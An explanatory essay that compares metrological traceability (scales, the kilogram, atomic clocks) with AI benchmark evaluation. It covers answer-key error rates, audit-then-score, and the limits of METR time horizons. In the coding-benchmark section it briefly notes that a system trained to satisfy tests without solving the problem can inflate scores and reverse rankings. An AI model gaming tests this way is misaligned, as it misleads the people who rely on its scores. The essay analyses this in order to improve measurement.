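# Can AI capability gains be verified when no external standard is better than the system measured?

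## What does it mean for a measurement to be traceable, and where does the chain end?

In metrology, the science of measurement, people trust an instrument because it has been compared with a more accurate one, which has been compared with a better one still, and so on up to the definition of a unit. This is called metrological traceability. Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a similar way, by giving a system a set of questions and reporting the share of its answers that match ones people wrote or approved. Both practices assume that the reference is better than the thing under test. That assumption fails at the top of every traceability chain, where no better reference exists. It also fails for AI once a system makes fewer errors than the people who supplied the answers. Metrologists have long had to keep their highest standards trustworthy with nothing better to check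 them against. It is an open question how far their methods can show that a new AI system is more capable than the last one.

### From a shop scale to the kilogram

The scale at an American supermarket checkout is at the bottom of a chain of measurements. *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory of the United States, describes the links. A state inspector loads the scale to its full capacity, typically 30 pounds, with known weights called "field standard weights" and reads the display. Moisture and wear change these weights slightly, so the state laboratory periodically compares them with working standards that it keeps on site. The laboratory calibrates the working standards against reference weights from NIST, and those reference weights periodically go back to NIST for comparison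 with the official kilogram.

Until 2019 the chain for mass ended in a single object, which defined the kilogram. VPR's *State's Weights And Measures Program Assures Vermonters Get What They Pay For* (2015), a local radio report, says it was kept locked up outside Paris with an armed guard. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, and shoppers did not notice the change. According to NIST's *Calibration of Mass Standards*, the international consensus value for the kilogram has an uncertainty of 0.020 milligrams, or 20 parts in a billion. NIST transfers that value to a pool of platinum-iridium and stainless-steel weights and makes its working standards from the pool.

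The usual definition of *metrological traceability* comes from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). It treats traceability as a property of a measurement result. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a stated reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty.

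JCGM defines calibration as a two-step process. First, someone establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of some standards. Then they use that relation to turn later readings into results. If a 5-pound weight reads 5.02 on a scale that adds the same error to every reading, the user subtracts 0.02 from later readings. JCGM defines a *calibration hierarchy* as a sequence of calibrations from the reference down to the instrument in use, in which each calibration depends on the outcome of the one before.

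The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. JCGM warns in its entry for *measurand* that the quantity actually measured may differ from it. For example, an engineer who wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but measures it at 23 °C, when the rod is slightly longer, has to correct the result.

A measurement standard is a realisation of the definition of a quantity, with a stated value and uncertainty. The definition is written in words, and the realisation is the physical instrument or procedure that puts those words into practice. Under JCGM's entry *measurement standard*, a laboratory can obtain a realisation by building the unit up from its definition, setting up a highly reproducible physical effect, or adopting an object as the standard.

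Measurement uncertainty is the spread, expressed as a number, of the values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand given what is known. JCGM's entry *measurement uncertainty* gives the standard deviation as one way to express it. Metrologists still argue over the wording. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to redefine uncertainty as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", which would not change the arithmetic. Two-thirds of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025 liked the proposal, but the working group in charge of the vocabulary kept the old definition in its draft.

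Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) point out in *Metrological Traceability* that using an instrument that NIST has calibrated does not make a result traceable. Whoever reports the result has to document the measuring system and describe the chain of calibrations behind it. Even with a complete chain, the result's uncertainty may be too large for a given job. According to the JCGM entry, traceability does not rule out mistakes either.

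### How uncertainty grows along the chain

*Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025), a paper from New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory, illustrates what passes down a chain with a balance that adds the same unknown offset to every reading. To calibrate the balance, a technician weighs a standard weight and estimates the offset by subtracting the weight's certified value from the reading. The technician then subtracts that estimate from later readings. Three errors remain in each result: the balance's random scatter during the calibration, its random scatter during the weighing, and the error in the standard's certified value. Careful work and repetition can reduce the scatter but not the error in the certified value. If the standard weighs 10 milligrams less than its certificate states, every later result will be 10 milligrams too high.

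Suppose that the error inherited from the reference and the error made in the comparison are independent, so that knowing one gives no clue to the other. The two then reinforce each other about as often as they cancel, and on average their squares add:

u(result)² = u(reference)² + u(comparison)²

Here u is the standard uncertainty. If both terms on the right equal 1, the result has an uncertainty of √2, or about 1.41. Even a flawless comparison, with u(comparison) = 0, would only reduce this to 1, the uncertainty of the reference. JCGM notes that uncertainty necessarily increases along the sequence of calibrations.

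Calibration alone therefore cannot show that an instrument is more accurate than its reference. The instrument may well be more accurate, but nobody could learn this from the comparison. If a perfect instrument is compared with a reference whose typical error is 1, the two disagree by about 1, and an engineer who trusts the reference attributes the whole disagreement to the instrument. If the instrument instead has a typical error of 0.1, the typical disagreement is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. In practice, the two instruments' readings look the same.

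The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. If they are correlated, the sum gains another term, and the true uncertainty can be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

Metrologists mostly avoid the difficulty by using a reference much better than the thing it checks. A common rule of thumb in calibration laboratories is a factor of about four. If the reference has an uncertainty of 1 and the comparison has an uncertainty of 4, the result has an uncertainty of √17, or about 4.12. That is only 3% more than with a perfect reference, so for most purposes one can ignore the reference's errors.

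NIST's *Fundamental Considerations Associated with the Enforcement of Handbook 44 Codes* (2025) describes a one-third rule for American trade inspection. When an inspector uses a test weight without correcting for its known error, the weight's combined error and uncertainty must be less than one-third of the tolerance, which is the largest error the rules permit in a commercial scale or meter. Otherwise an accurate scale could fail because of a bad weight. If an inspector has to use a standard that doesn't meet this limit, the device's tolerance must be increased to allow for it, so the test still supports a verdict, though a weaker one.

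### The top standard has nothing above it

The factor of four compounds with each comparison. Four comparisons link a grocery scale to the official kilogram, so a factor of four at each one would require a national standard 256 times better than the scale. This is easily met for groceries, since an error of one-hundredth of a pound, which would cost somebody $10 on truffles at $1,000 a pound, is more than 200,000 times the uncertainty of the consensus kilogram.

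But the rule applies to the national standard too. Checking it the same way would require a standard four times better again, and then another to check that one. No laboratory can complete this regress, so in practice every chain ends at a standard that has never been checked against a better one.

Metrologists call a standard primary when its value does not come from calibration against another standard of the same quantity. JCGM's entry *primary measurement standard* gives two ways to get one. A laboratory can use a procedure that starts from other quantities, as when it establishes a standard of pressure from separate measurements of force and area. Or people can choose an object by convention, as they did with the old prototype kilogram. A standard made the first way still depends on other chains, in this case those for force and area. For the base units of the international system, Possolo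 and colleagues place the end of the chain at the definitions of the units and the procedures for realising them, as the General Conference on Weights and Measures has laid them down. For some other quantities, the chain may end at a national standard based on an agreed method.

Ending the chain at a definition helps because a unit's definition cannot be inaccurate. While the prototype defined the kilogram, its mass was exactly 1 kilogram by agreement, and no measurement could have contradicted that. But metal weights gain and lose tiny amounts of mass over the years, which is why the scientific community changed the definition in 2019.

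A unit can be defined exactly and still be realised inaccurately. The consensus kilogram has an uncertainty of 0.020 milligrams, which is an estimate of how far the realised kilogram may lie from the defined one. Metrologists could not get this estimate by comparison with a better kilogram, because none exists, so they have to defend it by other means.

### Good, better, and better by how much

People reporting that an instrument or system has improved often conflate three claims: that it is good, that it is better than its predecessor, and that it is better by a stated amount. The evidence for one of these can be sound while the evidence for the others is worthless.

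If two parcels are weighed in turn on the balance with the unknown offset, both readings include the offset and any error in the standard weight used to calibrate the balance. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels both errors. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* derives this cancellation, so a badly calibrated balance can give the wrong weight for each parcel and still give the right difference between them. Comparisons therefore seem not to need a traceable standard.

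The paper warns that this conclusion depends on its very basic model of the balance and may not hold after even a small change to that model. If the balance also stretches every reading by 10%, the heavier parcel still reads heavier, but a true difference of 100 grams appears as 110. If the stretch varies with the load in some unknown way, the readings still put the parcels in the right order, but the size of the difference between them means very little.

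The claim that a system is better than its predecessor can be right despite errors that would invalidate the claim that it is good, provided that those errors affect both systems alike. Calling a system good requires a correct reference and a purpose, because an uncertainty that is acceptable for weighing apples may be too large for weighing medicines. Saying how much better it is requires a scale on which equal differences stand for equal amounts, and many respected scales lack this property. Possolo and colleagues mention the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from talc to diamond according to which mineral scratches which. A scratch test can establish that topaz is harder than quartz, but the difference between their Mohs numbers has no meaning. Metrologists call such properties ordinal.

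### The same chain in AI evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a procedure for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of items on which the system's answer matches the answer key, the list of reference answers that people have written or approved. A system that matches the key on 850 of 1,000 questions scores 85%. Annotators, who supply or label the reference answers, may be paid crowd workers or specialists. For harder material, another group of experts may review their answers.

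Testing an AI system against an answer key is like checking a scale. The question is like the weight that the inspector puts on the scale, the system's answer is like the reading, and the key gives the value that the reading should show.

| Weighing | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Shop scale under test | AI system |
| Field weights | Benchmark questions |
| Certified values of the weights | Answer key |
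| State laboratory | Annotators |
| National laboratory | Expert reviewers |
| Definition of the kilogram | No general equivalent |

The uncertainty rule roughly applies to benchmarks too. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of those that could have been asked, a score of 85% has a standard uncertainty of about 1.1 percentage points, from √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000). This corresponds to u(comparison), and a longer test reduces it. Errors in the answer key correspond to u(reference), which would barely change with ten thousand more questions from the same annotators working in the same way. Reports of benchmark scores often give the sampling uncertainty but omit the uncertainty from the answer key.

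A benchmark score is a count of correct answers, and Possolo and colleagues discuss a similar count from medicine. A technician examines 100 white blood cells and finds 63 neutrophils, a particular type of cell, give or take 8. The count relies on two standards. One is the sequence of whole numbers, which is not in dispute. The other is the standard for what counts as a neutrophil, which has to come from outside the international system of units, for instance from a collection of reference images. A score of 850 out of 1,000 is the same sort of count, and its meaning depends on the standard for what counts as a correct answer. Possolo and colleagues accept that a classification can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises. By that criterion, a benchmark score could be traceable to its answer key.

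The official vocabulary has been slow to cover this area. In the current edition, JCGM's entry for *measurement* includes counting but excludes "nominal" properties, which are unordered categories such as the identity of a chemical base in DNA. A draft of the next edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to a vote between April and July 2026. It adds a chapter on sorting things into categories, with terms such as "examination uncertainty" and "examination traceability" that parallel those used for measurement. The JCGM minutes also mention a November 2025 workshop on AI and measurement uncertainty, where one lesson was that metrologists and AI researchers first need a shared terminology.

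Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *Singapore Consensus* that current approaches to measuring AI risk "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision". The paper sets out research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It adds that benchmarks often have weak validity. A test may pick up test-taking tricks instead of the intended capability, its results may not hold in real use, or it may fail to capture an abstract notion such as deception. In metrological terms, there is a gap between the measurand and the quantity actually measured, with no known correction like the one for a warm steel rod. The statement is the considered opinion of specialists, not an experimental finding, and it is about risk, but the tools it criticises include the benchmarks that developers use to report progress in general.

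Here too, one of the three claims can hold while another fails. Suppose one system scores 80% and its successor 85%. The successor matched the key on five more questions in every hundred, and that count is valid. But it may not represent a fixed amount of *capability*, because the last five questions may be far harder than the five before them. The ranking is also less secure than it was for the parcels. An error in the standard weight shifted both readings equally, but an error in the answer key can take a mark from a system that answers correctly and give one to a system that makes the annotator's mistake.

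Better documentation and stated uncertainties for answer keys would help with some of this, but they would not give the chain an end. Metrologists could end the chain for mass by agreeing on an object because the size of a unit is a matter of choice, and a kilogram one percent heavier would have served trade just as well. The correct answer to a chemistry question is not a matter of choice, so although a community can give every score a clear reference by agreeing to treat an answer key as correct, any wrong answers in the key remain wrong.

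## What happens to a test when the system outperforms its answer key?

Wrong answers in a key limit the score that an accurate system can get. Suppose that a share e of the key is wrong, and that a system answers a share a of the questions correctly, whether or not the key has them right. Suppose also that when the system and the key are both wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer. The system then gets a mark only where both are right, so roughly:

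score = a(1 − e)

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, says around 6.5% of the questions are faulty in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers subjects from history to genetics. If every fault is a wrong answer in the key, a system that answers every question correctly scores about 93.5%. A system that matches the key on every question, including its mistakes, scores 100%, so the test ranks it higher even though about 6.5% of its answers are wrong.

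MMLU scores have levelled off about where this formula predicts. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Lee, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and AI companies have stopped reporting their scores. If GPT-4.1 never repeated a wrong answer from the key, its 90.2% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 96.5%.

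When a system with true accuracy a is graded against a key with error rate e, it loses a share (1 − a)(1 − e) of the marks through its own errors and a share ae because it is right and the key is wrong. The second share is larger once the system is more accurate than the key (a > 1 − e). For example, if a = 98% and e = 6.5%, the system loses about 84 marks on 1,000 questions, but its answer was right on about 64 of those. Treating each lost mark as a system failure would therefore be wrong about three-quarters of the time.

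### Why a shared error does not cancel

Errors in the answer key also make it harder to tell good systems apart. On 1,000 questions, systems with true accuracies of 98% and 100% would score about 91.6% and 93.5%. If each system answers its own random sample of questions, that 1.9-point gap is about 1.6 times its standard error, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. With a flawless key, the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors. Matching that with the faulty key would take about 8,000 questions.

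Giving both systems the same questions removes most of this noise, since a question with a wrong key then costs both of them a mark. But this only works if both really do lose the mark. Let c be the share of the key's mistakes that a system repeats, and let a now stand for its accuracy on the correctly keyed questions. Then:

score = a(1 − e) + ce

The gap between two systems is:

(a₁ − a₂)(1 − e) + (c₁ − c₂)e

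A balance's offset cancels when two parcels are compared because it shifts both readings equally, but an answer key's mistakes cancel only if both systems repeat them equally often. Suppose the key is wrong on 6.5% of questions. A system that is always right scores 93.5%. A system that is right on 98% of the correctly keyed questions and repeats 29% of the key's mistakes also scores 93.5%, however long the test is.

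A system might repeat a key's mistakes because it learned the same misconception as the annotators, or because the key was in its training data. It can also repeat them by luck. If a question has four options and the key is wrong, a system that picks one of the three wrong options at random will match the key a third of the time.

### Error rates in recent audits

The estimate for MMLU comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), for which annotators manually checked a subset of the questions, recorded the type of any error, and looked up the original source where they could find it. Not every faulty question has a wrong key. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an Arabic language model, describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks by three AI judges. For about half of the questions that the audit removed, at least two judges found fault with the reference answer. Other faults included ambiguous wording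 and multiple correct options, and an accurate system may or may not be marked wrong on questions with these faults.

Benchmarks for turning plain-language questions into database queries seem to be in much worse shape. *SALUS* (2026) presents a team of AI agents that flags tasks with annotation errors. The agents miss some errors and raise some false alarms, so the researchers measured both rates on random samples of 200 tasks that people had labelled by hand. If the agents flag a share T of the faulty tasks and a share F of the sound ones, they flag Te + F(1 − e) overall. Solving for e gives:

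e = (share flagged − F) / (T − F)

By this method, about 39% of the tasks in the development set of BIRD, one such benchmark, contained annotation errors (95% confidence interval: 33% to 45%). The estimate was still 37% after the BIRD team's November 2025 update, and it was 27% for Spider, a similar benchmark. If each of these errors caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored only 61% on the earlier version of BIRD. Errors on this scale can also affect rankings. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites a separate audit in this field in which correcting the questions and reference queries changed which methods came out ahead.

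People usually respond to high scores by making harder tests, but the way they select hard questions can fill a test with bad ones. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) finds that 8.09% of 30,908 labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, differ from corrected ones. For ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models tend to get wrong, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at about 36%, based on human relabelling. The two rates are not directly comparable because ImageNet-Hard also draws on other sources, but selection alone can greatly increase the share of wrong labels. In the example above, the system with 98% accuracy lost 84 marks on 1,000 questions, and a "hard" test built from those 84 questions would have a wrong key for 65 of them.

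Error rates can also be very low. *ATBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, each labeled safe or unsafe. Before release, two reviewers checked every record and a third settled their disagreements. They changed only 5 of the 1,000 safety verdicts, but also 165 finer labels, such as the type of failure or harm. The reviewers were on the team that built the benchmark and could see the existing labels, so they may have changed fewer than outsiders who couldn't see the labels would have.

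Coding benchmarks often replace the written key with a suite of automatic tests, which can make the opposite error of accepting wrong answers. In SWE-Bench, for example, systems repair bugs in real software. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* reports that an earlier project, UTBoost, added tests to SWE-Bench and exposed incorrect repairs that the original tests had accepted. If a suite accepts a share f of wrong answers, a system with true accuracy a scores a + f(1 − a). A perfect system still gets 100%, but the gaps between systems shrink. With f = 20%, true accuracies of 80% and 90% become scores of 84% and 92%. A system that has learned to satisfy the tests without solving the problem has a higher f than its rivals, which can reverse the ranking here too.

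### A test with no items hard enough

Even a benchmark with a flawless answer key can measure little further improvement once a system solves nearly everything in it. The best-known example is the time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete with 50% probability. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours.

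METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time t:

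log(odds of success) = β(log H − log t)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% horizon, since the odds are even when t = H. Locating H requires both tasks the system solves and tasks it fails. If it solves almost everything, curves with very different values of H fit the results about equally well. Similarly, an inspector with only 30 pounds of weights can't check a 100-pound scale over its full range.

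METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in its suite, none longer than 30 hours. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result to about 8 or 20 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate was good evidence that the model could do long tasks, but it did not reliably show how much better the model was than Opus 4.6.

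The choice of curve also matters. METR found that reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and log t with a flexible one, fitted to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

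Fixing this by adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to be timed on them. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to attempt one.

METR extended its suite in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks raise the ceiling of the test, but most of their human times are estimates, so the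 reference is less certain.

How much this matters depends on the claim. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. An error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The error cancels as it did in the parcels example. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would cause such an error, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out with the available data.

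Longer tasks are also harder to score. A program can check the results of most of METR's original tasks, and METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when the scoring considers the work as a whole. Only a few tasks in the new suite call for judgement. In one, METR's staff rated evaluations that models had designed and found none good enough to use. Faisal also reports the writer Ramez Naam's analysis of internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. Differences this large suggest that the chart measures something narrower than usefulness at work, however precise its individual points are.

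### Letting the system dispute the key

If errors in the key account for many of an accurate system's lost marks, someone should re-examine the key before scoring the system. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) call this procedure audit-then-score in *DeepFact*. Their benchmark consists of claims from long AI-written research reports. The key gives each claim a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradictory", and a written rationale. When a system disagrees with a verdict, it submits its own verdict with evidence. An auditor, either a human expert or another AI system, compares the two rationales and revises the key if the system's is stronger. The system is scored only after this audit, and its score applies to that version of the key.

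To see whether this improves a key, the researchers recruited PhD-level specialists to judge claims from reports on topics the specialists had published on. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and made most of these by planting an error in a sentence from a report. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then audited the verdicts of three progressively stronger AI systems, one per round, and the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%.

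The starting figure probably understates how good the experts were. An expert inclined to trust the reports would do much worse on the hidden claims, because about four-fifths of them were false, compared with 27% of the other claims in the test set. Some of the later gain may also have come from looking at the same claims again. Still, the experts did not just defer to the AI. Huang and colleagues broke down how verdicts on the hidden claims changed during an audit, and found that in 22.4% of cases an expert who had been wrong accepted a correct verdict from the system, while in 13.3% an expert who had been right rejected a wrong one. A wrong verdict misled an expert who had been right in only 2.8% of cases. In the 11.2% of cases where both began wrong, the expert never found the right answer.

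An audit that covers only disagreements will tend to miss shared errors of this kind. If the system and the key give the same wrong answer, the answer is marked correct and the audit never checks it. Huang and colleagues also tried their fact-checking system on older datasets and re-examined the cases where it disagreed with the labels. Its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. Many of the disputed labels may well have been wrong. But a check like this can only raise a score, because it never re-examines answers that were marked correct.

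If the auditor settles every dispute correctly, the system's score is too high by ce, the share of questions on which it repeats the key's mistake. The table applies this to imaginary systems, again with 6.5% of the key wrong. The third system answers correctly wherever the key is wrong.

| System | True accuracy | Score against the key | Score after an audit of its own disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
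| Always right | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Right on 98%, never repeats the key's mistakes | 98% | 91.6% | 98% |
| Right on 98% of correctly keyed questions, repeats 29% of the key's mistakes | 96.2% | 93.5% | 98.1% |
| Copies the key | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

The system that copies the key never disagrees with it, so nobody audits its answers. Audit-then-score partly solves this by applying each correction to every system. Once the system that is always right has disputed all the key's wrong answers, the copying system drops to 93.5%. An error that every system shares with the key would still go uncorrected. *Jais 3* likewise acknowledges that its own audit could not detect faults in questions that all the selected models had answered "correctly".

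The key could also drift towards the judgments of whichever systems keep challenging it, especially if other AI systems do the auditing. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts re-audit the benchmark whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.

Auditors can estimate the number of shared errors by checking a random sample of the agreements. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) did something similar for its own labels. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws in software, and the audit used language models to look for inconsistencies in its task materials. Two rounds of labelling agreed on 1,400 tasks and disagreed on 107, which experts settled. Human reviewers then examined 90 of the 1,400 without seeing the earlier labels, which led the audit to change two labels. Both were among 25 tasks sampled from a group of 149, so an estimated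 12 or so labels in that group are wrong, or 0.85% of the 1,400. Because this estimate is based on only two errors, the true number could be three times as high. The estimate also excludes mistakes by the human reviewers.

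## How is a clock shown to be better than the clocks that define the second?

The International System of Units defines the second by caesium atoms. According to *On a definition of the SI second with a set of optical clock transitions* (2019), physicists have, since the late 2000s, built clocks that use other atoms, and they control the errors of these clocks better than those of the best caesium clocks. Comparing the newer clocks with the official second cannot confirm this, because the official second is less certain than they are. The evidence comes instead from itemised accounts of the newer clocks' errors and from comparisons among those clocks.

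### The caesium second

The lowest energy level of a caesium-133 atom is split into two slightly different states, and microwaves of the right frequency switch the atom from one to the other. Since 1967 the second has been the time those microwaves take to complete 9,192,631,770 cycles. Parker (2012) notes in *The uncertainty in the realization and dissemination of the SI second* that the definition refers to an atom at rest at absolute zero. No laboratory has such an atom, so the builders of a caesium clock have to work out how far their atoms' frequency differs from the ideal one.

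The best caesium clocks are called fountains. Lasers cool a cloud of atoms to about a millionth of a degree above absolute zero and toss it upwards. The cloud rises through a metal cavity containing microwaves and falls back through it about half a second later. Each pass does half the work of switching the atoms to another state. If the microwaves and the atoms have stayed in step during the flight, the second pass completes the switch. Otherwise fewer atoms change state. A detector counts the switched atoms, and the electronics adjust the microwaves to keep that number at its peak.

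When the atoms' flight lasts half a second, this peak is about 1 hertz (cycle per second) wide. Parker gives the best fountains of 2012 an uncertainty of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one second in about 80 million years. To achieve this, physicists had to locate the centre of the peak to within about 4 millionths of a hertz. An older design, which sends a hot beam of caesium atoms through the microwaves, has an uncertainty of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ at best.

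### An accuracy figure without a better clock

To quantify a fountain clock's accuracy, its builders list every effect known to shift the atoms' frequency. They find the size of each shift, subtract it, and estimate how wrong the correction could be.

The effect of gravity is the easiest to calculate. Clocks run faster at greater heights, by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ per metre near the Earth's surface. International time is based on the rate of clocks at sea level, so NIST's fountain in Boulder, Colorado, needs a correction. Parker gives it as −1.8 × 10⁻¹³, with an uncertainty of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, equivalent to about 30 centimetres of height. The correction is 450 times as large as the fountain's total uncertainty, but the uncertainty in the correction adds almost nothing to that total.

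A fountain needs a weak magnetic field to keep different states of the atoms apart, and this field raises the clock frequency slightly. Physicists can measure the field with the same atoms, using another transition between their states that is far more sensitive to magnetism. In a field of 0.1 microtesla, that transition's frequency shifts by about 700 hertz, while the clock frequency shifts by about 0.0004 hertz. If physicists measure the sensitive frequency to within 0.7 hertz, they know the field to within 0.1%. The clock's shift is proportional to the square of the field, so they know the shift to within 0.2%.

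Heat radiating from the walls lowers the frequency by a fraction that depends on the fourth power of the absolute temperature T:

shift ≈ −1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ × (T / 300 K)⁴

An error of half a degree at room temperature therefore changes the correction by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. In a later fountain, NIST-F2, NIST reduced the shift itself by a factor of about 200 by cooling the flight tube to about 80 K.

Collisions between the atoms are harder to calculate, so physicists vary them instead. They run the fountain with a dense cloud and then with one half as dense. If the shift is proportional to the density, the frequency with no collisions is:

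f(zero) = 2 × f(half) − f(full)

This extrapolation magnifies the noise. If each of the two averages has an uncertainty of 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁶, the result has an uncertainty of √(2² + 1²) × 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The list of these entries is called the uncertainty budget. The budget below is for an imaginary fountain in Boulder, in units of 10⁻¹⁶. The gravity row uses Parker's published figures, and the other rows use the round numbers above and an assumed collision shift.

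| Disturbance | How physicists find its size | Shift | Uncertainty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Calculate it from the height | +1,800 | 0.3 |
| Magnetic field | Measure it with a more sensitive switch in the same atoms | +465 | 0.9 |
| Thermal radiation | Calculate it from the temperature | −170 | 1.1 |
| Collisions | Vary the density and extrapolate to zero | −10 | 2.0 |
| Total | Add the squares of the uncertainties and take the root | | 2.5 |

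Real budgets have more rows, such as those for imperfections in the microwave cavity. The best fountains now have total uncertainties of roughly 1 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

This work required thermometers, surveying, and physical theory supported by other experiments, but not a better clock. The method's weakness is that the table omits any disturbance nobody has thought of. A laboratory can also make a mistake in the table and never notice it, so physicists compare clocks built by different groups.

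### Ten fountains compared

Comparing fountains is awkward because they seldom run at the same time. A typical fountain operates for between 10% and 80% of the year. Physicists bridge the gaps with International Atomic Time, a time scale that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) calculates once a month. In 2012 the calculation used data from about 400 commercial atomic clocks, which are less accurate than fountains but run continuously.

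Parker works through an example. One fountain measures the rate of International Atomic Time for ten days with an uncertainty of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and another does the same over the next ten days. The time scale's own rate may have wandered in between, which adds 11.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The uncertainty of the comparison, in units of 10⁻¹⁶, is then:

√(5² + 5² + 11.5²) = 13.5

If both fountains had run over the same ten days, it would have been 7.1. A comparison can therefore be much less certain than either clock in it.

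Averaging over years helps. Parker compared ten fountains from seven laboratories in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, using data from March 2008 to May 2011. Their stated uncertainties ranged from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Parker took the weighted mean of the ten frequencies and tested whether the clocks' distances from it fitted their stated uncertainties, using the Birge ratio:

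R = √[ Σ (xᵢ − mean)² / uᵢ² ÷ (n − 1) ]

Here xᵢ is a clock's frequency, uᵢ is its uncertainty and n is the number of clocks. If the laboratories have estimated their uncertainties correctly, R should be near 1. A much larger value would mean that some laboratories had missed an error, and a much smaller one would mean that they had overestimated their uncertainties. For the ten fountains, R was 1.23, so they disagreed slightly more than their uncertainties implied. Chance alone would produce a ratio at least this high about one time in seven, and Parker judged the distribution reasonable.

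The test is good at catching a mistake in one laboratory, but it would miss a mistake common to all ten. If the accepted formula for thermal radiation were wrong by 1%, every room-temperature fountain would be off by about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the same direction, and the Birge ratio would hardly change. Bridging gaps and distances also adds uncertainty to the comparison, which can hide a small error in a fountain.

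### Faster ticks

Optical clocks replace microwaves with laser light. The light in a strontium clock completes about 429 trillion cycles per second, some 47,000 times as many as caesium's microwaves. A disturbance that shifts both frequencies by the same number of hertz therefore causes a proportional error about 47,000 times smaller in the strontium clock. Electronics cannot count cycles this fast, so physicists use a frequency comb, a laser that produces evenly spaced frequencies, to link the light's frequency to a microwave frequency that electronics can count.

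*Towards a Re-definition of the Second Based on Optical Atomic Clocks* (2015) describes optical clocks as increasingly better than the best caesium clocks. In *Fulfillment for the Redefinition of the SI Second*, Weyers lists four clocks that had reached an uncertainty of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ by November 2024: a strontium clock at JILA, a joint institute of NIST and the University of Colorado; an ytterbium clock at NIST; and aluminium-ion clocks at NIST and at HUST, a university in Wuhan, China. In July 2025, NIST physicists reported an uncertainty of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ for an aluminium-ion clock, a few hundred times smaller than that of the best caesium fountain clocks.

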